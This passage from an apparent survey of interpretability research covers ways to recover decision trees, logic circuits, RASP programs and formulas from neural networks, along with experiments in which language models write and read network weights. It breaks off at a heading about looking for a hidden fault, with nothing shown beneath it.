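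*Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) presents a prototype that builds decision trees from a network, but it does not show that the trees are equivalent to the network. The prototype runs the network on a chosen set of inputs and works backwards from each output. At every unit it keeps only the connections that contribute more than a certain share of the total, and it merges the resulting paths into a tree. If ten connections each contribute a tenth of a unit's sum and the threshold is a fifth, all ten are discarded. Seidel and Borghoff acknowledge that clearer paths come with lower accuracy, and they leave measuring agreement with the original network to future work.

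### Compiling networks into Boolean circuits

Exactness is easier to achieve if every value in the network is 0 or 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use 0/1 inputs and units that output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can still be any real numbers. One of their examples is a unit that outputs 1 when

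1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

Checking all eight possible inputs shows that this is the same as "if C is off, at least one of A and B must be on, and if C is on, both must be on". The rule describes the unit's behaviour exactly, without the decimals.

Each unit thus becomes a small circuit of and-, or- and not-gates, and connecting these circuits in the same way as the units gives a circuit for the whole network. (Some researchers skip this translation by training networks of logic gates from the start.) You can still see which gates belong to which unit, but most questions about the circuit are hard to answer. Shi and colleagues therefore compile it again, into a sentential decision diagram, in which the parts that feed into an and-gate never share an input variable and at most one of the alternatives that feed into an or-gate can be true at a time. A computer can then count the inputs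 that lead to a "yes" by multiplying at the and-gates and adding at the or-gates. The second compilation reorganizes the circuit around the inputs, so the original units are no longer visible.

The networks distinguished two handwritten digits in 16 × 16 black-and-white images. They had two layers of small image filters and one output unit. Shi and colleagues trained them with S-shaped activation functions and then replaced these with step functions, so the diagrams exactly represent the networks with step functions. The network that distinguished 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

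The diagram showed that, for one image of a 0, three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the network's output. As long as those three stay white, the network outputs "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still output "0". They also found pixels near the middle of the image that had no influence on the output, because it never depended on the filter that read them.

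In another experiment, they compared two networks for telling the digit 1 from the digit 2, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, flipping the first network's answer took 11.77 changed pixels, while flipping the second's took only 3.62. Testing on sample images could only have estimated these averages. However, most of the 2²⁵⁶ images are noise, and on real test images the figures were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61 pixels.

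The precision of the weights is a serious obstacle. The diagram for a single unit with integer weights needs at most about n·W nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Each additional decimal digit multiplies W by about ten. For single units with 256 inputs, two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

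Networks with 1-bit weights avoid this problem. If every weight is +1 or −1, a unit turns on when at least n of its inputs match the signs of their weights, so the n-of-m rules that Alexander and Mozer used as approximations become exact. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) translates the blocks of such networks into conditions of this kind and encodes them as binary decision diagrams, in which each node tests one 0/1 variable. Network size still limits the whole approach, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) describes the earlier compilation methods as suitable only for small networks.

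### From an equivalent tree to an interpretable network

These translations invite a simple argument:

1. Every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree.
2. Decision trees are interpretable.
3. If a network is equivalent to something interpretable, the network is interpretable too.
4. Therefore, every ReLU network is interpretable.

The equivalence is a theorem, but decision trees are interpretable only when they are small and their questions are simple. Lipton's point about long rule lists applies here too. The tree for a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, and each question compares a weighted sum of 784 pixels with a threshold. Even a single path is hard to follow, because it takes 100 such questions, or 78,400 multiplications, which is about the same work as running the network. Monke and colleagues call their own trees "possibly too complex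 to understand" and use them to calculate how much each input matters.

An interpretable tree also may not make the network interpretable, at least for someone who wants to change the network. In the exclusive-or tree, a person can replace the leaf 2 − s with the number 5 and still have a valid tree. No ReLU network computes the resulting function, because it jumps at s = 1 and ReLU networks are continuous. In a deep network, changing one first-layer weight can also alter questions and leaves throughout the tree.

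The trees may still be useful even if nobody reads them, because a computer can use them to give exact answers to questions that people care about. For instance, Monke and colleagues used the formulas at the leaves to check popular methods for estimating the importance of inputs, and found that these methods failed to reproduce explanations known to be correct.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to compute answers to several questions about models with 0/1 inputs. Its results for decision trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge.

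| Question | Trees and diagrams | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

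A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but its "no" answers are the easy ones to check, here with a single counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is in this class because it requires searching through sets of inputs and checking, for each set, every combination of values for the remaining inputs.

The table supports the defender on robustness and counting. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard even for a tree, although a computer can quickly find one that contains nothing superfluous by starting with all the input variables and dropping each one that isn't needed. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that the problem becomes polynomial for trees if the set of variables has to determine the output for every possible input instead of one particular input. But that set consists of all the variables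 that ever make a difference. For the digit networks, it would include every pixel except the unused ones, so it would explain little.

Applying the table to the trees of ReLU networks raises two more basic problems. First, "polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than the network. Second, the table covers trees in which each node tests one input, whereas the nodes in the trees of ReLU networks test weighted sums of inputs. A tree with one such test is equivalent to a single unit, for which counting is #P-complete. The compiled diagrams avoid the second problem, but they can also become exponentially large.

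As with the recursive queries, changing the form doesn't remove the difficulty, in this case because networks can contain hard logical problems. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) converts any list of conditions such as "A or not B or C" into a small ReLU network in polynomial time. Finding an input that makes the network signal that all the conditions hold means finding values that satisfy them all, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Considering only realistic inputs, which would exclude a 1 that the network reads as a 0 because of three pixels, doesn't generally avoid the difficulty either. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that the difficulty of interpreting the network still dominates when explanations have to hold only for inputs from the intended distribution.

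Complexity matters more for choosing a tool than for judging whether people can understand a model, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that low complexity is the same as being understandable. For a single question, such as whether changing five pixels can flip one answer, Shi and colleagues consider general logic solvers more scalable. Compilation is worth the effort when the question involves counting, as average robustness does, or when someone has many questions about the same small network.

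## Recovering programs and formulas from trained networks

Decision trees and logic circuits have a fixed number of inputs, while a transformer accepts texts of different lengths and applies the same weights at every position. A program suits a transformer better because one line of code can apply to every position at once. The usual language for such programs is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021.

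RASP programs work with two main types of variables, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as sequences and selectors. A sequence has one value for each position, and a selector corresponds to a matrix of attention weights. This short program, in the notation of a recent dialect, computes exclusive-or for each token and the one before it in a string of 0s and 1s:

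```
s    = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k == q-1))
prev = aggregate(s=s, v=token)
y    = element_wise_op(token, prev, func=xor)
```

For the string 0 1 1 0, y is 1, 0, 1 from the second position on. The select line corresponds to the part of an attention head that compares positions. Each position has a query (q) and a key (k), and the head gives the most weight to the keys that best fit the query. Here, that is the key of the previous position. The aggregate line corresponds to the rest of the head, which averages the values (v) at the selected positions. The element_wise_op line corresponds to an MLP layer. Another operation, project, corresponds to the transformer's final matrix and turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

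*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) states a theorem that a depth-k program in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, can define a set of strings if and only if a fixed-precision transformer of depth k can recognize that set. The theorem shows only that such a transformer exists, and training might produce a different one with no readable program inside.

### Decompiling a transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in small transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. They first translated the whole transformer into a dialect called D-RASP, then removed as much of the program as they could.

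The translation starts from two variables, token and pos, which record the token and the position as lists with a single 1 and otherwise 0s. The transformer multiplies them by learned matrices E and P, so the residual stream at position i begins as E·token(i) + P·pos(i). An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K then compares positions i and j by computing

(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token(j) + P·pos(j))

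Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a select line. The term that compares tokens with tokens contains the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has a row and a column for each vocabulary token. A reader can therefore look up how strongly one token attends to another, which is impossible with Q and K alone. The head's output becomes two aggregate lines, one for tokens and one for positions. The MLP layer becomes an element_wise_op, and every variable gets a project line at the end. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines.

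Layer normalization complicates the translation from transformer to program. Before each layer, the transformer divides the numbers in the residual stream by their standard deviation, which depends on all of them, so the stream no longer splits neatly into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation. They prove that if this holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer for every input, and the residual stream after each layer can be calculated from the program's variables. The translation then preserves the mechanism as well as the behaviour. It doesn't preserve every weight, since doubling Q and halving K leaves the program unchanged.

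The program also becomes enormous as layers are added. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and every head has a select line for every pair of variables. For one task, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by training gates that switch off its connections and replace them with learned constants. The training rewards agreement with the original model and penalizes every connection that remains. It begins with whole components and moves on to finer parts, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines. The same training finds the constants for layer normalization. Next, the method tries to split each MLP operation into operations with a single input, and to replace learned functions and matrices with ready-made ones such as "k == q". A program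 counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the original model at every position that matters for the task. The researchers choose the shortest successful program.

Both models in the example above reduced to a three-line program. Their task was to find the most frequent token in a string. The program averages the token variable over all positions and uses the result directly as the scores.

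### Which models have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program. For the best model on each task, the results were:

| Type of task | Tasks | Model works on longer inputs | Short program found | Short program found in the other models |
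|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (sorting, copying, counting and so on) | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages (rules for valid strings) | 17 | 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a program were binary addition, copying strings with many repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s). The five failures among the formal languages are harder to explain. One is the language of strings without three 0s in a row. The model was 100% accurate at every length tested, but its behaviour changed when a constant replaced the standard deviation in layer normalization. Perfect accuracy in tests therefore doesn't guarantee that this method will find a short program, even when the rule is simple.

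Whether a model can be decompiled is also less closely related to whether it works on longer inputs than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per algorithmic task from different random starting points. For one task, they decompiled two models, although none of the ten worked reliably on longer inputs. For another, all ten worked on longer inputs, but they could decompile only seven.

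The repeated training is encouraging in other respects. The ten models trained on the most-frequent-token task had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all ten gave the same program. This makes it less likely that the program is an accident of one pruning run.

### A recovered program

One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each position, the model has to name every symbol that may come next, including the end of the string. This is the recovered program, with more descriptive variable names:

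```
share      = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
score      = element_wise_op(share)
logits     = project(inp=score, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line has an empty selector, so it weights all positions so far equally and computes the shares of a's, b's and the marker that opens every string. The second line turns these shares into a score for each symbol, the third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth converts each score into a yes or no.

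The marker occurs exactly once, so the model can compare counts even though it has only shares. After "aab", the shares of a, b and the marker are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another "a" is allowed if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the marker's share. Here the difference is 1/4 and four times the marker's share is 1, so another "a" is allowed. A "b" is also allowed because there are more a's than b's, but the string cannot end yet because the two counts are not equal. After "aaaa", the difference is 4/5, which equals four times the marker's share, so a fifth "a" is not allowed.

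These thresholds do not appear in the code. They are implicit in the function in the second line, which no ready-made operation could replace well enough, and Huang and colleagues inferred them from its output for eleven sample inputs. Most operations in the recovered programs still contain learned numbers, because ready-made operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. Many of these learned operations are easy to read once plotted, though. In the sorting program, the select matrix has its largest entries where the key is slightly greater than the query, so each number attends to the next larger one.

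All of these models are small, with at most four layers and a residual stream of at most 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, but it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Training a transformer for extraction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, make extraction easier by changing the network. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list instead of adding it to the existing values, so features can't overlap. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLP layers consist of tiny networks that usually read two numbers and return one. During training, each choice of what to read or copy starts as a weighted mixture of options and gradually becomes a single selection.

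After training, software checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest of the last few values. It then fits a formula to each tiny network and assembles everything into Python code. For the exclusive-or of neighbouring tokens, with x for the current token and p for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(x − 0.41) − 0.61
y = −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·p

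Multiplied out, this is x + p − 2xp, apart from rounding, which equals exclusive-or for 0s and 1s.

The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. The exceptions were bit addition (99%), balanced parentheses (98%), div_3 (67%) and a task about magnetic motion (2%). An older method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, was perfect on 21 of the same tasks. That method can't handle fractions, whereas the Discrete Transformer also did well on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

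The constraints limit what the model can learn. With two inputs per tiny network, a small model failed to learn the parity of three neighbouring bits. Its typical error was 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering one half. Allowing three inputs solved the problem, but more inputs also make the search for formulas harder. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer, and most of the experiments used sequences of just ten numbers. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognizing palindromes. The main limitation is that the method needs a specially designed transformer, so it can't be used to interpret existing ones.

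### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) work with existing language models but explain only part of each one. They record an attention head's attention weights on a set of simple stories and give a summary to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a Python function to predict those weights from the text alone. Claude then revises the function once, given its best and worst predictions. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150.

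They then tried every program on every head. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head. Because heads can share programs, fewer than 1,000 were enough to cover GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

The score for a match is the overlap between the real and predicted attention weights. It equals the sum of the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger. Hayes and colleagues report average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

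A program can reach an overlap of this size and still miss what matters in a head's attention. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the previous one. A program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%, without using the previous token, which may be the only part that matters. Many heads in GPT-2 do attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that the easiest heads to imitate contribute little to the model.

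The researchers therefore also replaced the models' real attention weights with the programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 16% on average in the best case. Programs from the wrong category increased it by more than 1,000% with fewer than a tenth of the heads replaced, but they are a weak baseline, because deleting the heads altogether did much less damage. The right programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

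So at least some of the programs capture something the models use. But they replace only the part of an attention head that selects which positions to read from. They leave unchanged the matrices that determine what the head takes from those positions and how it writes that into the residual stream. A program for attending to the previous token fits a head that copies the token's identity just as well as one that copies only whether it was a verb.

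The real head also computes its attention from the residual stream, while the program uses the original text. Editing an earlier layer may therefore change the head's attention, but not the program's. The program can be a good substitute for the head in normal use and still incorrectly predict the effect of an edit.

### Symbolic regression

The formulas in the Discrete Transformer come from symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. PySR, a widely used program, starts with a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly changes, combines and simplifies them. It measures complexity by counting a formula's parts. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) gives the example of 3x + a, which has five parts: the 3, the x, the a, the multiplication and the addition. PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each level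 of complexity, and the user decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

Fitting the outputs directly is awkward for a network that sorts inputs into two classes, because the network can distort the quantity it relies on. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, gets around this by fitting directions instead. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units learned to tell whether

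g = x1² + 2·x2²

is greater than 1. Suppose the number it computes just before its final yes-or-no step is g³. The gradient, which shows how a quantity changes with each input, is (2·x1, 4·x2) for g and 3g²·(2·x1, 4·x2) for g³. At the point (1, 1), these are (2, 4) and (54, 108). They differ in length but point in the same direction, and the same is true of any smooth distortion that keeps the order of the values. Wetzel therefore scales all gradients to length 1 and searches for a formula whose gradients point the same way as the network's. The search recovered x1² + 2·x2².

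The method works for any neuron whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, and *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) applies it to single neurons inside networks. Wetzel calls this kind of interpretation functional rather than mechanistic. The formula describes what the neuron responds to, but not how the 2,000 hidden units calculate its output.

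*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) provides software that fits formulas to any component of a network and can then run the network with the formulas in place. One of the networks learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, from a single trajectory. The network predicted best on that trajectory, but the formulas had a much lower error over 200 new ones. That makes the formulas useful to a physicist, but they can mislead someone who wants to understand the network, because a formula that succeeds where the network fails can't be an accurate description of the network there.

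A network may also not have learned a general formula. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and colleagues of transformers that had learned to predict the motion of planets accurately. Symbolic regression found different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

A lot of work on symbolic regression looks for formulas that describe data rather than networks. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) recovered all 120 noise-free equations in a standard physics benchmark, using a network only to break each problem into simpler ones. In *MorphingNet* (2026), the trained network is itself a formula, so writing it down loses nothing, but the formula can be very long. One formula had 48 operations and 519 constants before a further step, which allows a limited error, reduced it to 0.796·e^(z2)·sin(z1).

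### The same answers from a different algorithm

Researchers usually test a recovered program on inputs they didn't use to make it. But even if the program's outputs match the network's perfectly, the two may use different algorithms, as the different exclusive-or networks did.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs that detect the letters "ab". One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current one is "b". The researchers turned both into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr and ran them on all 30 strings of one to four a's and b's. The two transformers agreed at all 98 positions. Testing more strings wouldn't distinguish the programs, because both are correct.

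Other programs agree only on the kind of input that the researchers test. The bracket program uses the shares of a's and b's, which don't depend on their order. It therefore has the same information after "ba" as after "ab" and allows the string to end, although "ba" is not correctly nested. A second program could also remember whether the b's have ever outnumbered the a's and, if so, allow nothing more. The two programs disagree on "ba" but agree on every correctly nested string of any length, and Huang and colleagues used only such strings for training and testing.

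Wetzel found a similar case in a trained network. In the data for one experiment, the products x1·x2 and x3·x4 were either both greater than 1 or both less than 1. Symbolic regression on the data alone found the rule x1·x2 > 1. The network's gradients showed that it instead used x1·x2 + x3·x4, which separates the same data with a threshold of 2. The two rules disagree on an input with x1·x2 = 1.5 and x3·x4 = 0.2, because the first product is above 1 but the sum, 1.7, is below 2. The data contained no inputs of this kind, so testing the first rule on any amount of similar data would not have revealed that the network used a different one.

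The exclusive-or formula from the Discrete Transformer has the same weakness. The tiny network behind it receives only 0s and 1s, so the formula search had just four inputs to fit. If the network uses ReLUs, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example, its output is piecewise linear and can't equal a product such as x·p over a whole range of numbers, so the multiplication would come from the formula search rather than the network.

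Interventions can separate programs that no ordinary test can. In another task, about a spring, Zhang and colleagues extracted the rule

y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

and then, after hiding the two most recent outputs from the model, the rule

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so they produce the same sequence from matching starting values. But if someone adds 1 to y(t−1) and changes nothing else, y(t) rises by 1 under the first rule and stays the same under the second.

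D-RASP programs have more support than a formula fitted to outputs, because their lines come from particular heads and layers and the pruning consists of interventions. But some steps preserve only behaviour. When the method splits an MLP operation, it trains small new networks to replace it, and these may not work the same way. The pruning also shows that the remaining parts are sufficient once constants replace the others, but the original model could still have been doing the same job in two ways at once. A first check on the bracket model would be to run it on "ba" and see whether it allows the string to end.

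## Writing programs into weights and reading them back

Researchers can check a program they recover from a network against the original if the weights were converted from a known program, but a trained network has no original to check against.

The exclusive-or network shows how such a compilation works. Suppose the program counts the inputs that are on, checks whether both are on, and if so subtracts 2. A compiler assigns one hidden unit to each variable. The count is x1 + x2, so h1 gets two weights of 1 and a bias of 0. The check has to give 1 for a count of 2 and 0 for anything lower, so h2 gets the same weights and a bias of −1. The output unit then computes h1 − 2h2. These are the same nine numbers as before, but each was derived from the program rather than learned in training.

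Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this for transformers. It starts from a program in RASP and gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, so the variables don't overlap. It then fills in the attention and MLP weights that compute each variable from earlier ones. Lindner and colleagues propose the compiler mainly for experiments. Researchers can run an interpretability tool on a compiled transformer and check whether it finds the mechanism they put there. They can also replace parts of a trained model with compiled parts to test how well they understand it. Lindner and colleagues did not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way, and they list realism among Tracr's limitations. A tool that works on compiled transformers may fail on trained ones, whose features overlap.

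### Sutra's round trip

Compiled weights are ordinary numbers, so further training can change them, and the source code then no longer matches the network unless it is updated too. *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) presents a programming language designed to allow that update. Its programs compile to neural networks, and Leonhart reports writing a trained weight back into the source code.

Sutra's values are mostly vectors from an existing language model that stays fixed. It represents true as 1, false as −1 and unknown as 0. In this logic, "a and b" is normally the smaller of the two values, but that function has a kink where a and b are equal, which gets in the way of training. Sutra uses a smooth formula instead:

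AND(a, b) = ½(a + b + ab − a² − b² + a²b²)

The AND formula equals the smaller input for all nine combinations of 1, 0 and −1. The formula for the exclusive-or of a and b is even simpler, −ab. Between those values, the formulas can give odd results. For example, AND(0.5, 0) is 0.125, which is more than the smaller input, 0.

For the round trip, Leonhart trained a program that sorts 24 words into three classes. Each class has a prototype vector, and a word belongs to a class if its vector is similar to that class's prototype and not to the other two. A single number, the gain, multiplies every similarity. Training adjusted the prototypes and the gain together, raising the accuracy from chance to 100% and the gain from 1 to about 1.43. Leonhart then replaced the gain variable in the source code with the number 1.431431 and recompiled the program. Its outputs matched those of the trained network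 to within 0.0000002.

But only the gain was written back into the source code. The prototypes, which hold more than 2,000 numbers, stayed outside it, and the recompiled program had to receive them separately. In Leonhart's comparison, training the prototypes alone with the gain fixed at 1 still gave 100% accuracy, while training the gain alone with the prototypes fixed left accuracy at chance. So readers can now see a number in the program that the classifier doesn't need, but not what it learned about words, which is in the prototypes. The rule is readable because Leonhart wrote it before training, and training couldn't change it. Leonhart also didn't test the classifier on new words.

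### A language model as the compiler

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could compile programs into weights without compiler software. The four MIT researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for networks that play miniature Atari games. One was Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Astra had to return all 20,486 weights in one reply, without using tools or testing the network.

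Astra's network averaged 517 points in Breakout, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard method for learning from rewards. That comparison favors Astra, because other researchers have reached about 679 with a well-tuned version of PPO, though they may have counted scores differently. Astra's networks scored lower than PPO's in the other two games, Asterix (53 to 55) and Seaquest (53 to 89).

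Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute started a three-day replication the day after the MIT post appeared. Their three attempts, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, scored 514, 550 and 307 on Breakout. To rule out that Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these variants averaged 515, while its network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them.

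The networks have far fewer non-zero weights than trained ones, and some of their weights are much larger. In the MIT network for Breakout, only 815 weights are non-zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Some weights are as large as 1,000, which makes the units act like on/off switches. In a network trained with PPO, nearly every weight is non-zero, the median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9.

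Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out that the MIT post lacked an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison by asking several models for Python programs instead of weights. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Earlier models could already write programs that played well, so the improvement was in translating strategies into weights.

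### Decompiling what a model compiled

If the weights are a translated program, it should be possible to translate them back. Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. The models had the weights, the architecture and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or the game. Both finished within about six minutes, and both found the same plan:

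```
direction = which way the ball is moving         (2 units)
landing   = column where the ball will come down (4 units)
move the paddle towards landing                  (second layer)
```

The two Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Across 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. Neither model includes any connection from the bricks, so the network plays without using them.

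Astra described its design when it wrote the weights, and the decompiled plan matches that description. This match is stronger evidence about the mechanism than most recovered programs have. Other programs might fit the same weights, as Méloux and colleagues found for exclusive-or, but Astra's description is a reason to prefer the decompiled plan.

Whether a program describes a network exactly can still depend on the set of inputs. The program for Astra's network is right even on boards that can never occur, such as ones that break the rules of the game, because the network's decision units always switch fully on or off. The decision units in Opus 5.5's own Breakout network have weights of 3 and −3 and can end up partly on, so rules describe that network exactly only for boards that can occur in play.

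Language models wrote all the networks in this experiment, so its success is weak evidence about trained networks, where nobody planned what each unit should do.

### Handwritten digits

Breakout is also unusually well suited to a compiler, because the board consists of 0s and 1s and a three-line rule plays well. No comparable rule is known for recognizing handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, which saw no images, for a network that reads handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools.

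| Classifier | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Astra's networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so Astra put some knowledge of digits into the weights. In the networks it wrote, the first layer detected strokes, loops and inked regions, and the second compared these with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Accuracy was high for 0s and 1s (74–86%) and low for 9s (17–23%). Astra's networks for digits turned on their side did equally well, at 49.4%, so it was probably not reproducing a memorized network here either.

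The template classifier in the middle row shows what was missing. It stores an average image for each of the ten digits, at 784 pixels per image, or 7,840 grey values in total, and picks the digit whose average is closest to the new image. One value might record that a certain pixel is usually fairly dark in a 9. This knowledge is graded, because each value shifts the answer a little and none decides it. In people it is also tacit. They can read a sloppy 9 at once but couldn't list how dark each part of it tends to be. A person describing a 9 would mention a loop and a tail, which is roughly what Astra built.

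The experiment changed both the kind of task and the amount of information available, so it doesn't rule out writing such knowledge down by design. Breakout's source code fully specifies the game, whereas no document fully describes people's handwriting. The template classifier is itself a very short program with a long table of numbers, which came from data that Astra never had.

A later experiment, described in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), gave the model more information. Claude Fable 5.2 could revise a digit network up to 50 times, but could not use fitting or automatic search. After each revision, it saw only the network's error, accuracy and table of confused digits on 10,000 training images. The three final networks scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on separate test images. In each run, Claude used 22 to 27 of the revisions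 to measure something about the training images, and later built a classifier from the measurements. Graded knowledge therefore did get into the weights without ordinary training, but it came from the data.

The two digit experiments used different models, and Toumbourou's network had small filters that slide across the picture, a design made for images. One of the first attempts in that experiment got 71% of the training images right before any feedback, so feedback can't explain the whole difference between the results. Neither experiment tests whether someone could decompile a *trained* digit network, and writing good weights may be hard for different reasons than reading them.

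### Reading trained networks

Takehi and colleagues showed Astra the 17,253 trained weights of a network that plays a small computer game and asked it to name the game without using tools. Astra was right for all four games. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. A single success is less reliable evidence of ability in weaker models. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a small open model could also identify the game, but in Goworek and colleagues' repeated trials that model was right only 50 times out of 132, compared with 17 out of 116 on shuffled weights.

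The games all use a 10 × 10 grid, and the network has separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles in each cell. Astra knew which inputs were which. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python can turn the first layer into a picture. For each input, the code takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the 32 outgoing weights. When these values are plotted on the grid, the larger ones for the player in Breakout form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man they form a maze. Training produces this pattern because an input that is never on has no effect on the network's output, so its weights stay at their small initial values.

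Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. Given an earlier network that had learned to use only six holes, Astra found exactly those six.

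In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never identified the ship as the shooter. It inferred an unusual rule only in the third game, where the player can't leave the middle row but the "up" and "down" actions still have strong weights. In one of three attempts, Astra concluded from this that the two actions fire shots.

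Takehi and colleagues removed the first and last layers of three small language models and asked Astra which attention heads copy earlier text. Astra used Python to multiply the models' weight matrices, and Maier reports that it picked out exactly the heads that measurements had identified. Human researchers had published this method years before. The method recovers a real part of the mechanism from trained weights, but only a part whose form was already known.

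### Looking for a hidden fault

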